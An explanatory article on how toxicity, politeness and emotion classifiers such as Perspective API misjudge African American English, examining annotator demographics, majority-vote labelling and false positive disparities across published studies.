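# Gender and racial discrimination in automated judgements of style, and what word-level analysis can do about it

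## How software learns to judge the style of a text

Automated style judgement is the use of software to rate how polite, formal, angry, offensive or warm a piece of writing seems to readers. News sites use these ratings to sort reader comments, and writing assistants use them to give advice on tone. The ratings may be unfair because people from different social groups write differently. Software trained on one group's sense of what sounds rude may penalise another group for writing as it ordinarily does.

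Style is how a text comes across, as distinct from its content. "Send it by Friday" and "Could you possibly send it by Friday?" make the same request in two styles. Perceived style is the style a reader attributes to a text, and it can differ from what the writer intended. A colleague may mean the shorter request as brisk and friendly, while the recipient finds it curt. Software mostly learns perceived style, because its training examples record readers' impressions and rarely writers' intentions.

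Some researchers define style more broadly, to include facts about the writer. *Style is NOT a single variable* (Kang and Hovy, 2019) presents a benchmark (a shared set of tests for comparing models) of 15 styles in four groups. Three of the groups cover formality and politeness; humour, sarcasm and metaphor; and emotion, offence, romance and sentiment. The fourth covers facts about the writer, including age, gender, ethnicity and education. Readers and models can pick up a writer's background from the same words they use to judge the writer's attitude, and much of the risk of discrimination comes from this overlap.

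### From readers' impressions to a score

Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, describe building a toxicity detector as a series of steps. (Toxicity is an umbrella term for offensive, abusive and hateful language.) A sampler collects texts, with or without searching for keywords. Annotators, whom the developer pays or recruits, label each text according to written guidelines. Software converts the texts into numbers, and a model learns to predict the labels from those numbers. Developers build politeness and emotion detectors in much the same way.

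The way developers collect training texts affects what a model learns. Garg and colleagues cite an estimate that at most 3% of tweets are harmful, so a developer would need a random sample of more than 33,000 tweets to find 1,000 harmful ones. Many developers therefore search for texts that are likely to be abusive. Some look for words from a list of known abusive terms, or for topics that tend to attract abuse. Others label a random sample and then use the keywords or user names in its harmful posts to find more. The resulting data can look very little like ordinary conversation. In the collection of 24,000 tweets that Kang and Hovy use for offence, 76% are labelled "offensive" and another 7% "hate". If a word on the search list appears mostly in texts with those labels, a model will tend to treat the word itself as evidence of abuse, however the writer used it.

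Kang and Hovy used a politeness classifier to steer a text generator and got output full of technical terms such as "OpenCV" and "bugs", because the polite and impolite requests in the training data came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

Annotators then read the texts, usually without knowing who wrote them, to whom, or in what setting. Hayati, Kang and Ungar (2021) acknowledge in *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?* that a full analysis of politeness or anger depends on these facts, and that their crowd workers judged texts without them. Garg and colleagues call supplying this information a double-edged sword. An annotator who knows that the writer belongs to the group that a word usually insults may recognise the word as harmless, but the same knowledge may also trigger the annotator's prejudice against that group and lead to a harsher label.

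Annotators disagree, so the developer has to combine several opinions into one label, usually by averaging numerical ratings or taking a majority vote on categories. Kang and Hovy had five people label each of 500 texts for all 15 styles, took the majority label and left out ties. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance, was 0.75 for politeness but only 0.41 for offence. A three-to-two vote that a tweet is offensive produces the same label as a unanimous vote, so a classifier trained only on the labels cannot learn that two of the five annotators saw no offence. The majority label discards the better-informed opinion if those two were the only annotators who knew the writer's dialect.

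A classifier is a model that assigns a text a label or a score. During training it predicts a label for each text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the annotators' labels. The model can use any pattern that helps, such as a swear word, a topic or a turn of phrase typical of one dialect. Developers test the finished classifier on texts that they held back from training. A high score there shows only that it reproduces the labels of that dataset. The model that Kang and Hovy trained on all their styles together reached an F1 score for offence of 93.4 on held-back tweets from the original dataset, but 45.9 on the 500 texts that their five annotators had labelled afresh. F1 runs from 0 to 100 here and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

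Most classifiers return a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold at which to act on it. That choice is a policy decision, though developers often accept a default.

### Perspective API

Perspective API is the best-documented example of such a system in use. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in February 2017 as a free service that scores the comments websites send it. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. It ties the score to the perceived impact of a text, so the score measures perceived style. The training data also reflects people's perceptions. *A new tool uses artificial intelligence to determine what speech is out of bounds* (The Ringer, 2017) reported at the launch that the New York Times supplied data on comments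 its moderators had flagged, and that Jigsaw hired thousands of crowd workers to judge whether Wikipedia comments were harassing.

Newspapers had reason to want the service because careful moderation takes time. In 2016 the Times could open comments on only about 10 percent of its articles, according to Google's *New York Times: Using AI to host better conversations*. The paper adopted Moderator, a tool that used Perspective to rank comments for human review by how likely moderators were to approve them. CNN (2017) reported that the eventual goal was to publish comments without human review.

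Elsewhere the score triggered an action directly. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, an early help page for the comment software Talk, gives a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment scores above it, Talk warns the commenter and lets them reword it. If the new version still scores too high, Talk holds it for a moderator to accept or reject.

Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day by February 2021. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 50 are social science studies that use it to measure online discourse, 29 use it to filter training text for language models, and 61 use it to evaluate the models.

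Toxicity scores are hard to interpret. According to Jigsaw's documentation, as a user quoted it on GitHub, a score of 0.8 meant that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading, arguing that the score measures neither agreement among annotators nor severity, and that Jigsaw normalised it against a dataset with equal shares of toxic and non-toxic texts, a balance that no real comment section has. If they are right, a threshold of 0.8 has no stable interpretation, and neither does 0.7, a cut-off that researchers have often chosen ad hoc. They also point out that Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, whereas its annotation scheme let annotators apply the label on either ground alone.

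Jigsaw will shut Perspective down after 31 December 2026. The company explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it offers no direct help with migration. Perspective's judgements will still have influence after the closure. Language models have already learned from text that it filtered, and Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative, learned from data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Hartmann's group has archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text, so some research on it can continue. But Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were, and outsiders who measure a disparity in the scores cannot trace it to the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw.

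Comment moderation is only one use of style scores. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn and colleagues, 2025) studies emotion AI, software that infers feelings from text. Hayati and colleagues name Crystal, Grammarly and Textio as commercial platforms that offer "style checkers" to writers. Mistakes in these products are harder to notice than a blocked comment, because a user may only get advice to rewrite a sentence that was already fine.

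### African American English

*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) describes African American English (AAE) as a variety of English with its own grammar, spoken mainly but not only by African Americans. Linguists have regarded it as a system in its own right, rather than standard English with mistakes, since William Labov's work in 1972. Outside linguistics, that view is still contested. Schools routinely assess AAE-speaking children against mainstream norms, and court reporters transcribe AAE far less accurately than their certification requires. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of nearly 33 million speakers, about 80% of African Americans in the United States.

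The best-known feature of African-American Vernacular English is probably habitual "be". "He be walking to school" means that he regularly walks to school. A reader who takes it for a mistaken "he is walking to school" misunderstands the sentence and misjudges the writer. Another feature is multiple negation, in which two or more negative words express a single negation. "I don't never have no problems" means that the speaker never has any. That example comes from *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares how people and language models use such features. The paper also notes that outsiders have long stigmatised them as improper or ungrammatical.

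The word "ass" has grammatical uses in AAE that have nothing to do with insult. In "I divorced his ass", "his ass" works as a kind of pronoun meaning "him". In "some random-ass bar", it intensifies "random". Ziems and colleagues warn that software may misclassify these constructions as obscenity. They asked AAE speakers in Atlanta to check their example sentences. The speakers found this group sensitive because outsiders had long mistaken the word for an expletive, and the researchers left it out of the check.

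Reclaimed slurs are slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostile meaning. Dorn and colleagues include positive or neutral use of the n-word among the AAE features they search for in text. Ziems and colleagues automatically built a dictionary of AAE equivalents from tweets, and it listed spellings of the n-word as counterparts of "dude".

"Ass" and the n-word are likely to be on any list of abusive keywords, so a search for abuse will also return friendly AAE tweets, and an annotator who does not know the dialect may label them offensive. Habitual "be" and multiple negation contain no rude words, so if a classifier penalizes them, it has learned something about the dialect itself. Not every AAE speaker uses such features all the time. De Timmerman and colleagues checked 100 excerpts of recorded conversation for five grammatical features and found none of them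 in 37 excerpts.

### Why false positives harm writers

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a classifier wrongly flags:

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

FP (false positives) is the number of harmless texts that the classifier flags, and TN (true negatives) is the number of harmless texts that it lets through. To compare groups, researchers calculate the rate separately for each. Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 harmless comments in AAE and 1,000 in other varieties of English, and flags 200 of the AAE comments and 50 of the others. The rates are 20% and 5%, so a harmless comment in AAE is four times as likely to be flagged. The calculation leaves out abusive texts, so a difference in how much abuse the groups post would not by itself explain the gap. A difference in error rates or scores between groups of writers is called a disparity, and researchers have measured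 disparities against AAE in both toxicity and emotion classifiers.

On a site with Talk's default settings, a commenter whose text is wrongly flagged as toxic gets a warning, then must either rewrite the comment or wait for a moderator. This is a nuisance if it happens once, but someone it happens to every week has reason to change how they write or to stop posting. Hartmann and colleagues therefore describe the over-flagging of AAE and reclaimed slurs as a silencing effect. Wrongly withholding a comment can cause both allocational harm, where people lose access to services or opportunities, and representational harm, where a system portrays their way of speaking as deviant, a distinction that De Timmerman and colleagues adopt.

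The false positive rate depends on which texts are labelled harmless, and annotators usually make that decision. If they labelled a friendly AAE tweet offensive, flagging it counts as a true positive, and the published gap is smaller than the real one. A low rate also doesn't guarantee a good classifier. A classifier that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero but misses every attack, including attacks on the writers the measure is supposed to protect.

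### The claim about words

In 2021, Hayati and colleagues introduced HUMMINGBIRD, a dataset in which crowd workers highlighted the words behind their style judgements. In the paper's ethics statement, they endorse the concern that "(mis)perceptions of style can foster gender or racial discrimination". They suggest that studying which words shape readers' impressions of style is "an important first step" towards solving the problem.

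Hayati and colleagues credit the 2021 version of Kang and Hovy's paper for the concern about discrimination, but that paper supports it only in part. Kang and Hovy call styles that relate to personal traits "ethically sensitive", ask for careful interpretation, and warn against misleading readings of the correlations that their model produced. They do not discuss how a misjudged style might lead to discrimination. Hayati and colleagues do not test this idea either, since they measure words and styles and do not compare groups of writers. The idea is plausible, but the evidence on it has to come from other work.

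The conjecture contains two questions. The diagnostic question is whether word-level analysis, meaning any method that identifies which words drive a person's or a model's judgement of a text, can find the source of a disparity. The practical question is whether acting on the findings makes a system fairer. Even if the analysis finds the source, acting on it may not make the system fairer. For example, an analyst might discover that "ass" accounts for most of the false flags on AAE comments and retrain the classifier to ignore it. False positives could well fall, but the classifier could also start to miss real insults that contain the word, or rely more on habitual "be" and multiple negation and go on flagging the same people.

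## How readers' race, gender and beliefs affect their ratings

A classifier learns to reproduce its annotators' labels, so if one group of annotators judges a kind of text more harshly than another group does, the makeup of the pool can change the classifier's scores. Researchers look for such differences by keeping each person's ratings separate, asking annotators about themselves, and comparing groups on the same texts. Readers disagree a great deal, but race and gender explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. Annotators' own race has so far made no detectable difference to their ratings of AAE.

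### Race, gender, age and education in POPQUORN

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) describe POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people. They recruited the annotators through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, to match the US population by sex, age and race. Two of their four tasks concern style. In one, 262 people rated 50 Reddit comments each, from 1 ("Not offensive at all") to 5 ("Very offensive"). In the other, 506 people rated the politeness of office emails from 1 to 5, as if a colleague had sent them. The emails came from the energy company Enron's archive, and other participants had rewritten nearly two thirds of them to sound more polite.

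Pei and Jurgens fitted a regression that gives each text its own baseline, so it compares groups' ratings of the same texts. The table shows how many points each group's ratings were above or below a reference group's on the five-point scale.

| Annotators | Compared with | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Asian | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| White | Asian | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| Hispanic or Latino | Asian | −0.41 | +0.06 (not significant) |
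| Women | Men | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 |
| Non-binary | Men | −0.24 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Aged 60–64 | Aged 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| College degree | High school | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.15 |
| Graduate degree | High school | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.14 |

Black annotators rated the same comments 0.29 points more offensive than White annotators did, and the same emails 0.13 points more polite. The two groups may have different standards for each style, or Black annotators may tend to choose higher numbers on any scale. Men and women did not differ significantly on offensiveness, and their difference on politeness was tiny. Pei and Jurgens picked many borderline comments, where they expected background to matter most, so the differences may be smaller on ordinary comments.

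The offensiveness results are also less certain than they first looked. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed them in *Who and What?* and noted that the original regression had a baseline for each comment but none for each annotator. If one Black annotator is strict, all 50 of her ratings come out high, and a regression that treats them as 50 independent observations overstates the evidence about Black annotators in general. When Maurer and colleagues added a baseline for each annotator, no demographic effect remained statistically significant. The estimate for Black annotators stayed at about 0.19, but its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, rose from 0.04 to 0.16. The difference may well exist, but 262 annotators are too few to establish it.

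Maurer and colleagues did not retest the politeness ratings, which have the same weakness. If the standard errors for those ratings also grew about 3.5-fold, the race and gender differences would no longer be statistically significant, but the difference between annotators with a high-school education and those with a college degree still would be.

Maurer and colleagues' main analysis, which covered four datasets, found that readers' demographics alone had few effects on ratings, and that combinations of demographics and features of the text mattered more. In POPQUORN, for example, older annotators gave clearly higher ratings to comments with more words from lists of hateful terms, but the number of such words made little difference to the youngest annotators' ratings.

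In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) looked for comments on which ratings split into separate groups, and tested whether sorting annotators by a trait such as gender explained the split better than sorting them at random. Gender and race helped to explain the splits in four datasets on toxicity, hate speech and chatbot safety. This result is compatible with the apparently opposite one above. If women rate one comment higher than men do and another comment lower, the differences cancel out in an average over all comments, even though gender explains both splits.

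*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that, compared with White annotators, Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of labelling a tweet sexist and Latino annotators had about half the odds. Offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN differed in the same direction. Gender again had no significant effect, and the tweet's content affected the label more than the annotator's demographics did.

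### Beliefs about race

Demographic categories only roughly indicate what people think. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured beliefs directly and, in two studies, asked participants to rate how offensive and how racist posts were. In the first study, 641 people in the United States rated the same 15 posts. Five were anti-Black but contained no swearing, such as "I don't get government benefits just for being white". Five were in AAE, with neither swearing nor prejudice, and five contained swear words but were neither anti-Black nor in AAE. In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which combined AAE or anti-Black content with vulgar words. Two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators rated each post.

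Sap and colleagues assessed racist beliefs with the Modern Racism Scale, a 1986 questionnaire. Respondents rate their agreement with five statements, including "Discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States." The scale measures resentment and denial of inequality more than open hostility.

In the first study, scores on the scale correlated strongly with ratings of anti-Black posts, at −0.51 for offensiveness and −0.57 for racism. Squaring these figures shows that the scale accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation between annotators in offensiveness ratings and a third in racism ratings. Annotators' race mattered much less. On average, Black annotators rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and White annotators rated them 3.59. The objection to POPQUORN's regression does not apply here, because Sap and colleagues averaged each person's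 ratings before comparing people.

The evidence on AAE is much weaker, although the paper's abstract presents the two findings side by side. In the first study, no belief or identity that Sap and colleagues measured was significantly associated with how offensive people found the AAE posts. Racist beliefs correlated only weakly (0.09) with ratings of how *racist* the posts were, accounting for less than 1% of the variation. Sap and colleagues suggest that some annotators connect AAE with Black identity and regard any reference to race as racist. In the second study, conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The link between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings fell just short of significance.

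Vulgar words may explain why politics mattered more in the second study. Many of its AAE posts contained them, while none in the first study did, and conservatives in the first study had also rated plain swearing as more offensive. Conservatives' ratings of racism in the second study were especially high for posts with the reclaimed n-word. Some of the apparent reaction to the dialect may therefore be a reaction to a few taboo words.

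Sap and colleagues expected White annotators to rate AAE as more toxic than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference in either study. In the first, the gap in offensiveness ratings was 0.14 standard deviations. Only about 83 of the 641 participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference, but a large one is unlikely. They point out that Black Americans vary in their attitudes to AAE, and that many people who are not Black now use it on social media. Their analysis also compared annotators by race, which is a poor guide to whether someone speaks the dialect.

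They then checked whose ratings Perspective's scores most resembled. For AAE posts, the scores correlated slightly more strongly with White annotators' ratings than with Black annotators'. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale than with those of people who scored low (0.29 and 0.17). Both differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot.

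### What a more diverse pool would change

Recruiting annotators from more varied backgrounds is a common remedy for biased labels. It should help a little with anti-Black posts, which Black annotators rated as somewhat more offensive than other annotators did. But these results give little reason to expect that adding Black annotators would, by itself, lower the ratings of posts in AAE.

Making a pool of raters more politically diverse could raise its offensiveness ratings for AAE. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform that Sap and colleagues used, tend to be White and liberal, so making the pool politically representative would mean adding conservatives, who rated AAE as more offensive in the second study. Conservatives also tend to score higher on the racist-beliefs scale, which had a correlation of 0.70 with conservatism but only −0.19 with being Black. A politically diverse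 pool could therefore rate AAE quite differently from a racially diverse one.

Recruiting raters from the group that a text is about can also shift ratings in either direction. *ModelCitizens* (2025) reports that outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than group members to content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to content targeting Asians. The result for Black people conflicts with the pattern Sap and colleagues found for anti-Black posts. The paper suggests that outsiders may overestimate harm to groups whose mistreatment gets much attention in the United States.

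Selecting annotators for relevant knowledge seems more promising for AAE. Sap and colleagues recommend including people who speak the dialect, or who understand that its typical words are not toxic in themselves. Developers could also tell annotators a tweet's likely dialect. Neither step would do much about annotators who see nothing wrong with anti-Black posts, because their ratings probably do not come from a lack of linguistic knowledge.

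### Different norms of politeness

Sociolinguistic research suggests that some readers disagree because they apply different and equally legitimate norms, rather than because of error or prejudice.

The most influential theory of politeness, by Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, explains it as a way of protecting "face", a person's public self-image, by showing solidarity or avoiding imposition. Troutman (2010), in *Attitude and Its Situatedness in Linguistic Politeness*, argues that the theory fits African American speech communities badly and would make many Black women seem impolite. Her study draws on interviews with 15 African American women, aged 20 to 74, about "talking with an attitude", a way of speaking that may involve sass, a pointed tone or an eye roll. The women described it as polite, impolite or neither, depending on who was speaking to whom. Among friends it could be playful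 and bring people closer. Several said that outsiders would find it rude, and one avoided it at work for that reason. Women aged 40 to 65 mostly associated it with confidence, while the younger women more often mentioned disrespect.

One of Troutman's examples is "Shut up!", which some Black women can use to express disbelief or encouragement, though most Americans would read it as a rebuke. MSUToday's *Faculty conversations Denise Troutman* gives the example of talking at the same time as someone else, which some people hear as an interruption and some African American speakers hear as enthusiasm and full involvement in the conversation. Troutman says such misunderstandings can get Black girls sent to the principal's office.

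Members of a community can also be insulted by a word that outsiders take as a compliment. In 2008 the Huffington Post ran a headline about seven-year-old Sasha Obama's "sassy" sunglasses. In *Sassy Sasha?*, Troutman (2021) analysed two Black women bloggers' objections to it. According to SciPod, a site that summarises research, calling a child sassy in their community usually means that the child has been disrespectful to adults. An annotator who did not know this would probably label the headline harmless.

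The fifteen interviews and two blogs establish that competent speakers can disagree about the same words without either side being wrong. They cannot show how common these norms are, and Troutman does not claim to speak for all African Americans. Words are harder to judge in writing. One interviewee said of attitude, "It's the way you say something, not what you say", but an annotator reading "Shut up!" cannot hear the tone of voice and has to rely on the norms they know.

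Pei and Jurgens cite Troutman's 2010 paper when they interpret the racial differences in their politeness ratings as valid cultural judgements. That interpretation may be right, but Troutman's study is only loosely related to theirs, because she studied conversation among Black women and Pei and Jurgens asked people to rate office emails from Enron.

### How a majority vote removes a minority

Even a well-chosen pool can produce one-sided labels if the developer keeps only the majority's opinion. Suppose that 70% of a pool would call a certain friendly AAE tweet offensive, while the other 30% know the dialect and would call it harmless. The developer draws five annotators at random. The tweet gets the label "offensive" if at least three of them belong to the 70%, which happens with probability

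10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

When 30% of the pool knows the dialect, about 84 out of 100 such tweets end up wrongly labelled offensive. If only 10% knew it, the figure would be 99, so tripling the share of knowledgeable annotators corrects only 15 labels. Using more annotators per tweet makes the labels less accurate. With 11 per tweet and 30% who know the dialect, about 92 of the 100 tweets get the wrong label.

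Averaging the ratings lets a minority of raters influence the result but hides their disagreement with the majority. If seven people rate a tweet 4 and three rate it 1, the mean is 3.1, almost the same as if all ten had found it mildly offensive.

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured the effect in real data. They calculated how well each of 1,481 people who had labelled texts as positive or negative agreed with the majority label. They used Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a small but statistically significant difference, while men and women did not differ significantly. Scores varied much more within each group. About a third of all annotators scored below 0.3, so majority voting had overridden the judgements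 of many individuals of every background.

Majority voting does little harm when nearly everyone agrees. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) reports that it captured opinions well in cases of clear sexism. It is riskier when annotators disagree, and quality control can add to the risk. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, warns that developers often raise their agreement scores by removing annotators who disagree with the rest, which excludes minority opinions before the vote.

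Developers can instead train a model to predict each annotator's label separately. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) takes this approach and argues that it preserves minority views better, but warns that a developer could undo the benefit by giving less weight to annotators who often disagree with the majority. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) uses a similar idea to estimate how members of the group that a text targets would rate it, and reports a 22% improvement over a model that ignores individual annotators. Someone still has to decide whose predicted opinion should count when a website uses the score to make decisions.

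These methods also need more ratings than developers usually collect. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that reliably attributing a split in ratings to a particular group can take up to 20 annotators per comment, but many datasets have three to five. If a group makes up a tenth of the pool and each text goes to five random annotators, 59% of the texts get no rating from that group.

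## How toxicity and emotion classifiers misjudge African American English

After a developer combines several annotators' opinions into one label per text, a classifier learns to predict that label for texts that nobody has rated. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examines how AAE is treated in both the annotators' labels and the classifier's output. It compares groups of writers, unlike the 2021 study of annotators' beliefs, which Maarten Sap also led.

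In its opening example, Perspective gives "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in AAE, a score of 95%.

### From labels to false positives

Sap and colleagues worked with two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train classifiers. A team led by Thomas Davidson built one in 2017 by searching Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online database of hate speech. Crowd workers labelled its 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues released the other in 2018. They started from a random sample, added tweets likely to be abusive, and had crowd workers label about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

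Neither dataset records who wrote the tweets, so Sap and colleagues estimated dialect with a statistical model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues published in 2016. Blodgett's team matched about 60 million tweets with census figures for the places they came from, and the model learned which words are typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. It estimates how likely a tweet is to be in AAE and how likely it is to be in white-aligned English, the variety typical of areas with many white residents.

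In the 2017 dataset, the AAE probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive", which means that the dialect estimate alone accounts for about 18% of the variation in that label. In the 2018 dataset, it had a correlation of 0.35 with "abusive". Its correlations with the labels for hatred were weaker, at −0.06 in the 2017 dataset and 0.14 in the 2018 one. Annotators were therefore much more likely to call AAE tweets rude than hateful.

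Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on tweets they had held back. Among tweets that the annotators of the 2017 dataset did not label offensive, the classifier flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets as offensive and 9% of the white-aligned ones, which made the AAE tweets about five times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

Some of those 463 tweets may be hateful tweets that the classifier put in the wrong category. The 2017 dataset has three labels, and about a quarter of the tweets not labelled "offensive" are labelled "hate speech". This matters less for the 2018 dataset, where only about 7% of the tweets not labelled "abusive" are hateful, yet the gap is just as wide. Per 1,000 tweets, the classifier wrongly labelled 260 in AAE as abusive, compared with 45 in white-aligned English.

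The opposite error was more common for white-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on the 2018 dataset failed to flag 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of the AAE tweets with those labels.

A classifier can produce such a gap even if every label is correct. In the 2017 dataset, 77% of all tweets are labelled "offensive", and given the correlation, the share among AAE tweets must be higher still. When the words of an AAE tweet don't settle whether it is offensive, a classifier makes the fewest errors on data like these by guessing "offensive". On ordinary Twitter, where abuse is rare, the same guess is usually wrong. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trace part of the problem to the search for Hatebase terms. Some of the terms that AAE speakers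 use were far more common on Twitter than the rest of the list, so the search collected too many AAE tweets, nearly all of them containing a suspect word, and better annotators would not have corrected that.

### Why the headline figure is "up to two times"

In their abstract, Sap and colleagues give a lower figure than five. They report that the classifiers were "up to two times" more likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in AAE or its author identified as African American. This figure comes from a different test, in which they ran the classifiers on two large collections of everyday tweets that nobody had rated for toxicity. One contains 56 million tweets with an estimated dialect. The other contains 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 survey participants who had stated their race, including 3,184 White and 374 African American people. For each group, they averaged the probability that each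 classifier assigned to each label.

| Measure | AAE or African American | White-aligned or White | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives for "offensive" (2017 dataset) | 46.3% | 9.0% | 5.1 |
| False positives for "abusive" (2018 dataset) | 26.0% | 4.5% | 5.8 |
| Average probability of "offensive", by dialect | 38.7% | 18.5% | 2.1 |
| Average probability of "abusive", by dialect | 24.6% | 11.4% | 2.2 |
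| Average probability of "offensive", by self-reported race | 20.0% | 13.5% | 1.5 |
| Average probability of "abusive", by self-reported race | 10.8% | 7.4% | 1.5 |

So "two times" is right for dialect, but the figure for race is one and a half. African American participants do not always tweet in AAE, and in that collection the correlation between self-reported race and estimated dialect was only 0.21. The ratios in the last four rows are also lower than the false positive ratios because they cover all tweets, including offensive ones that a classifier should flag whoever wrote them. The false positive rate is the relevant figure for a harmless writer's risk of being flagged, although Sap and colleagues could measure it only on datasets with unusually many suspect words.

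In December 2018 they also ran Perspective on every tweet in the two labelled datasets and on 100,000 random tweets from the two everyday collections. In the labelled datasets, Perspective's toxicity scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 and 0.45. In the everyday tweets, the correlation was 0.06 for dialect and 0.04 for self-reported race. Correlations this small are compatible with a serious disparity. If most tweets in both groups score close to zero, the overall correlation will be weak even when one group has twice as many tweets above the threshold at which a website acts.

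### Are the groups comparable?

Blodgett's model identifies AAE by its vocabulary, which creates a risk of circularity. If the n-word raises a tweet's estimated probability of being in AAE, and annotators call any tweet containing it offensive, dialect and offensiveness will be correlated in the data even if annotators react to nothing else about the dialect. Davidson and colleagues, who used the same model, acknowledge that this may have contributed to the disparities in their study.

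To check whether any single word was responsible, Sap and colleagues recalculated the correlations for each word without the tweets that contained it. Almost all the correlations held up, except the one between AAE and "hateful" in the 2018 dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the n-word. This check would not detect the combined effect of a dozen taboo words. Self-reported race is a better test because it does not depend on vocabulary. The disparity remains under that test, at 1.5 instead of 2.1, but we cannot tell from the data how much of the drop comes from removing the circularity and how much from African American participants who were not writing in AAE.

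The ratios for everyday tweets also depend on an assumption, which Sap and colleagues state in a footnote, that the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another. If the AAE tweets in the collection did contain more insults, even a perfect classifier would flag more of them. False positive rates avoid this assumption but rely on the annotators' labels, which are in doubt.

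Davidson and colleagues tried to get around the problem by comparing tweets that share a word. They trained simple classifiers, which use only words and short phrases, on five datasets, including the 2017 and 2018 ones. They then ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset labelled 17.3% of the AAE users' tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the other group's. The one trained on the 2018 dataset labelled 17.8% and 8.0% "abusive". It also labelled AAE users' tweets "spam" 1.9 times as often, although that label has nothing to do with rudeness.

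In one of the five datasets, feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled the tweets because they were considered experts. The resulting classifier still labelled 2.3% of AAE users' tweets as sexist, compared with 1.2% of other users' tweets. Expertise in discrimination evidently does not replace knowledge of the dialect, or at least it did not make up for how the tweets were collected.

For the second comparison, Davidson and colleagues looked only at tweets containing the n-word in its "-a" spelling, which many African Americans use innocuously. Most gaps shrank and some reversed. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset labelled 57.8% of AAE users' tweets with the word as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the others, and labelled most of the rest offensive. Counting both labels, this classifier and the one trained on the 2018 dataset each flagged over 99% of the tweets in both groups.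 The author's dialect therefore made almost no difference to whether these two classifiers flagged a tweet containing the word. AAE users were flagged more because they used the word fifteen times as often, in 2.25% of their tweets compared with 0.15%.

Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison for "bitch", which appeared in 1.7% of AAE users' tweets and 0.5% of the others, and the two classifiers again flagged nearly every tweet that contained it. Overall, the classifier trained on the 2017 dataset flagged 22.2% of AAE users' tweets as hateful or offensive and 8.4% of the others, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. The difference in how often the groups used the two words can account for at most about 3.5 points, or a quarter of the gap. The rest must come from other words or other features of the tweets. Davidson and colleagues suspect that some of these features are innocuous, but they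 did not examine what their classifiers had learned.

### Telling annotators about the dialect

If annotators misread AAE because they do not recognise it, telling them what they are reading should help. Sap and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 1,351 tweets from the 2017 and 2018 datasets. They recruited separate workers for three conditions and collected five ratings per tweet in each. In the control condition, 110 workers saw only the tweet, while 143 others saw the tweet and its estimated dialect, and 81 saw the tweet and a note on the author's likely race. All answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

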